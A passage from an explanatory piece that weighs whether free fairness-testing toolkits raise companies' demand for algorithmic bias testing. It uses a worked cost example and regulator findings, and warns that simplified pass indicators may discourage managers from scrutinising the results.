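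The opposing view is that toolkits can't create demand for testing. Companies could download them free for years while few practitioners had heard of them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau judged some credit card lenders' searches for fairer models inadequate, though free software was available to those lenders too. The 2026 review also cites two studies in which work on explaining models' decisions gained support once customers visibly wanted it. This work differs from fairness testing but competes for the same staff and budgets.

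The amount of work a test takes matters in both views, but toolkits reduce only part of it. Suppose the test in the earlier example needed eight hours of calculations on top of its 300 hours of labelling. A toolkit that cut the calculations to one hour would save about 2% of the total. If the company already had the outcomes and the demographic data, the same toolkit would save seven of the eight hours needed.

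Better software is therefore most likely to increase testing where the data exists and someone already wants the results. The growth in toolkit use since 2023 fits this, but it doesn't show how much the software contributed, because companies were also hiring specialists and preparing for new laws.

Making results easier to read is also risky, because a manager who sees a green tick may stop asking questions, and a team that only has to produce the tick has little reason to look for a more suitable measure. The toolkit would be more useful if the manager asked for the error rates in each group, the number of people in the test, and the team's reason for choosing that measure.
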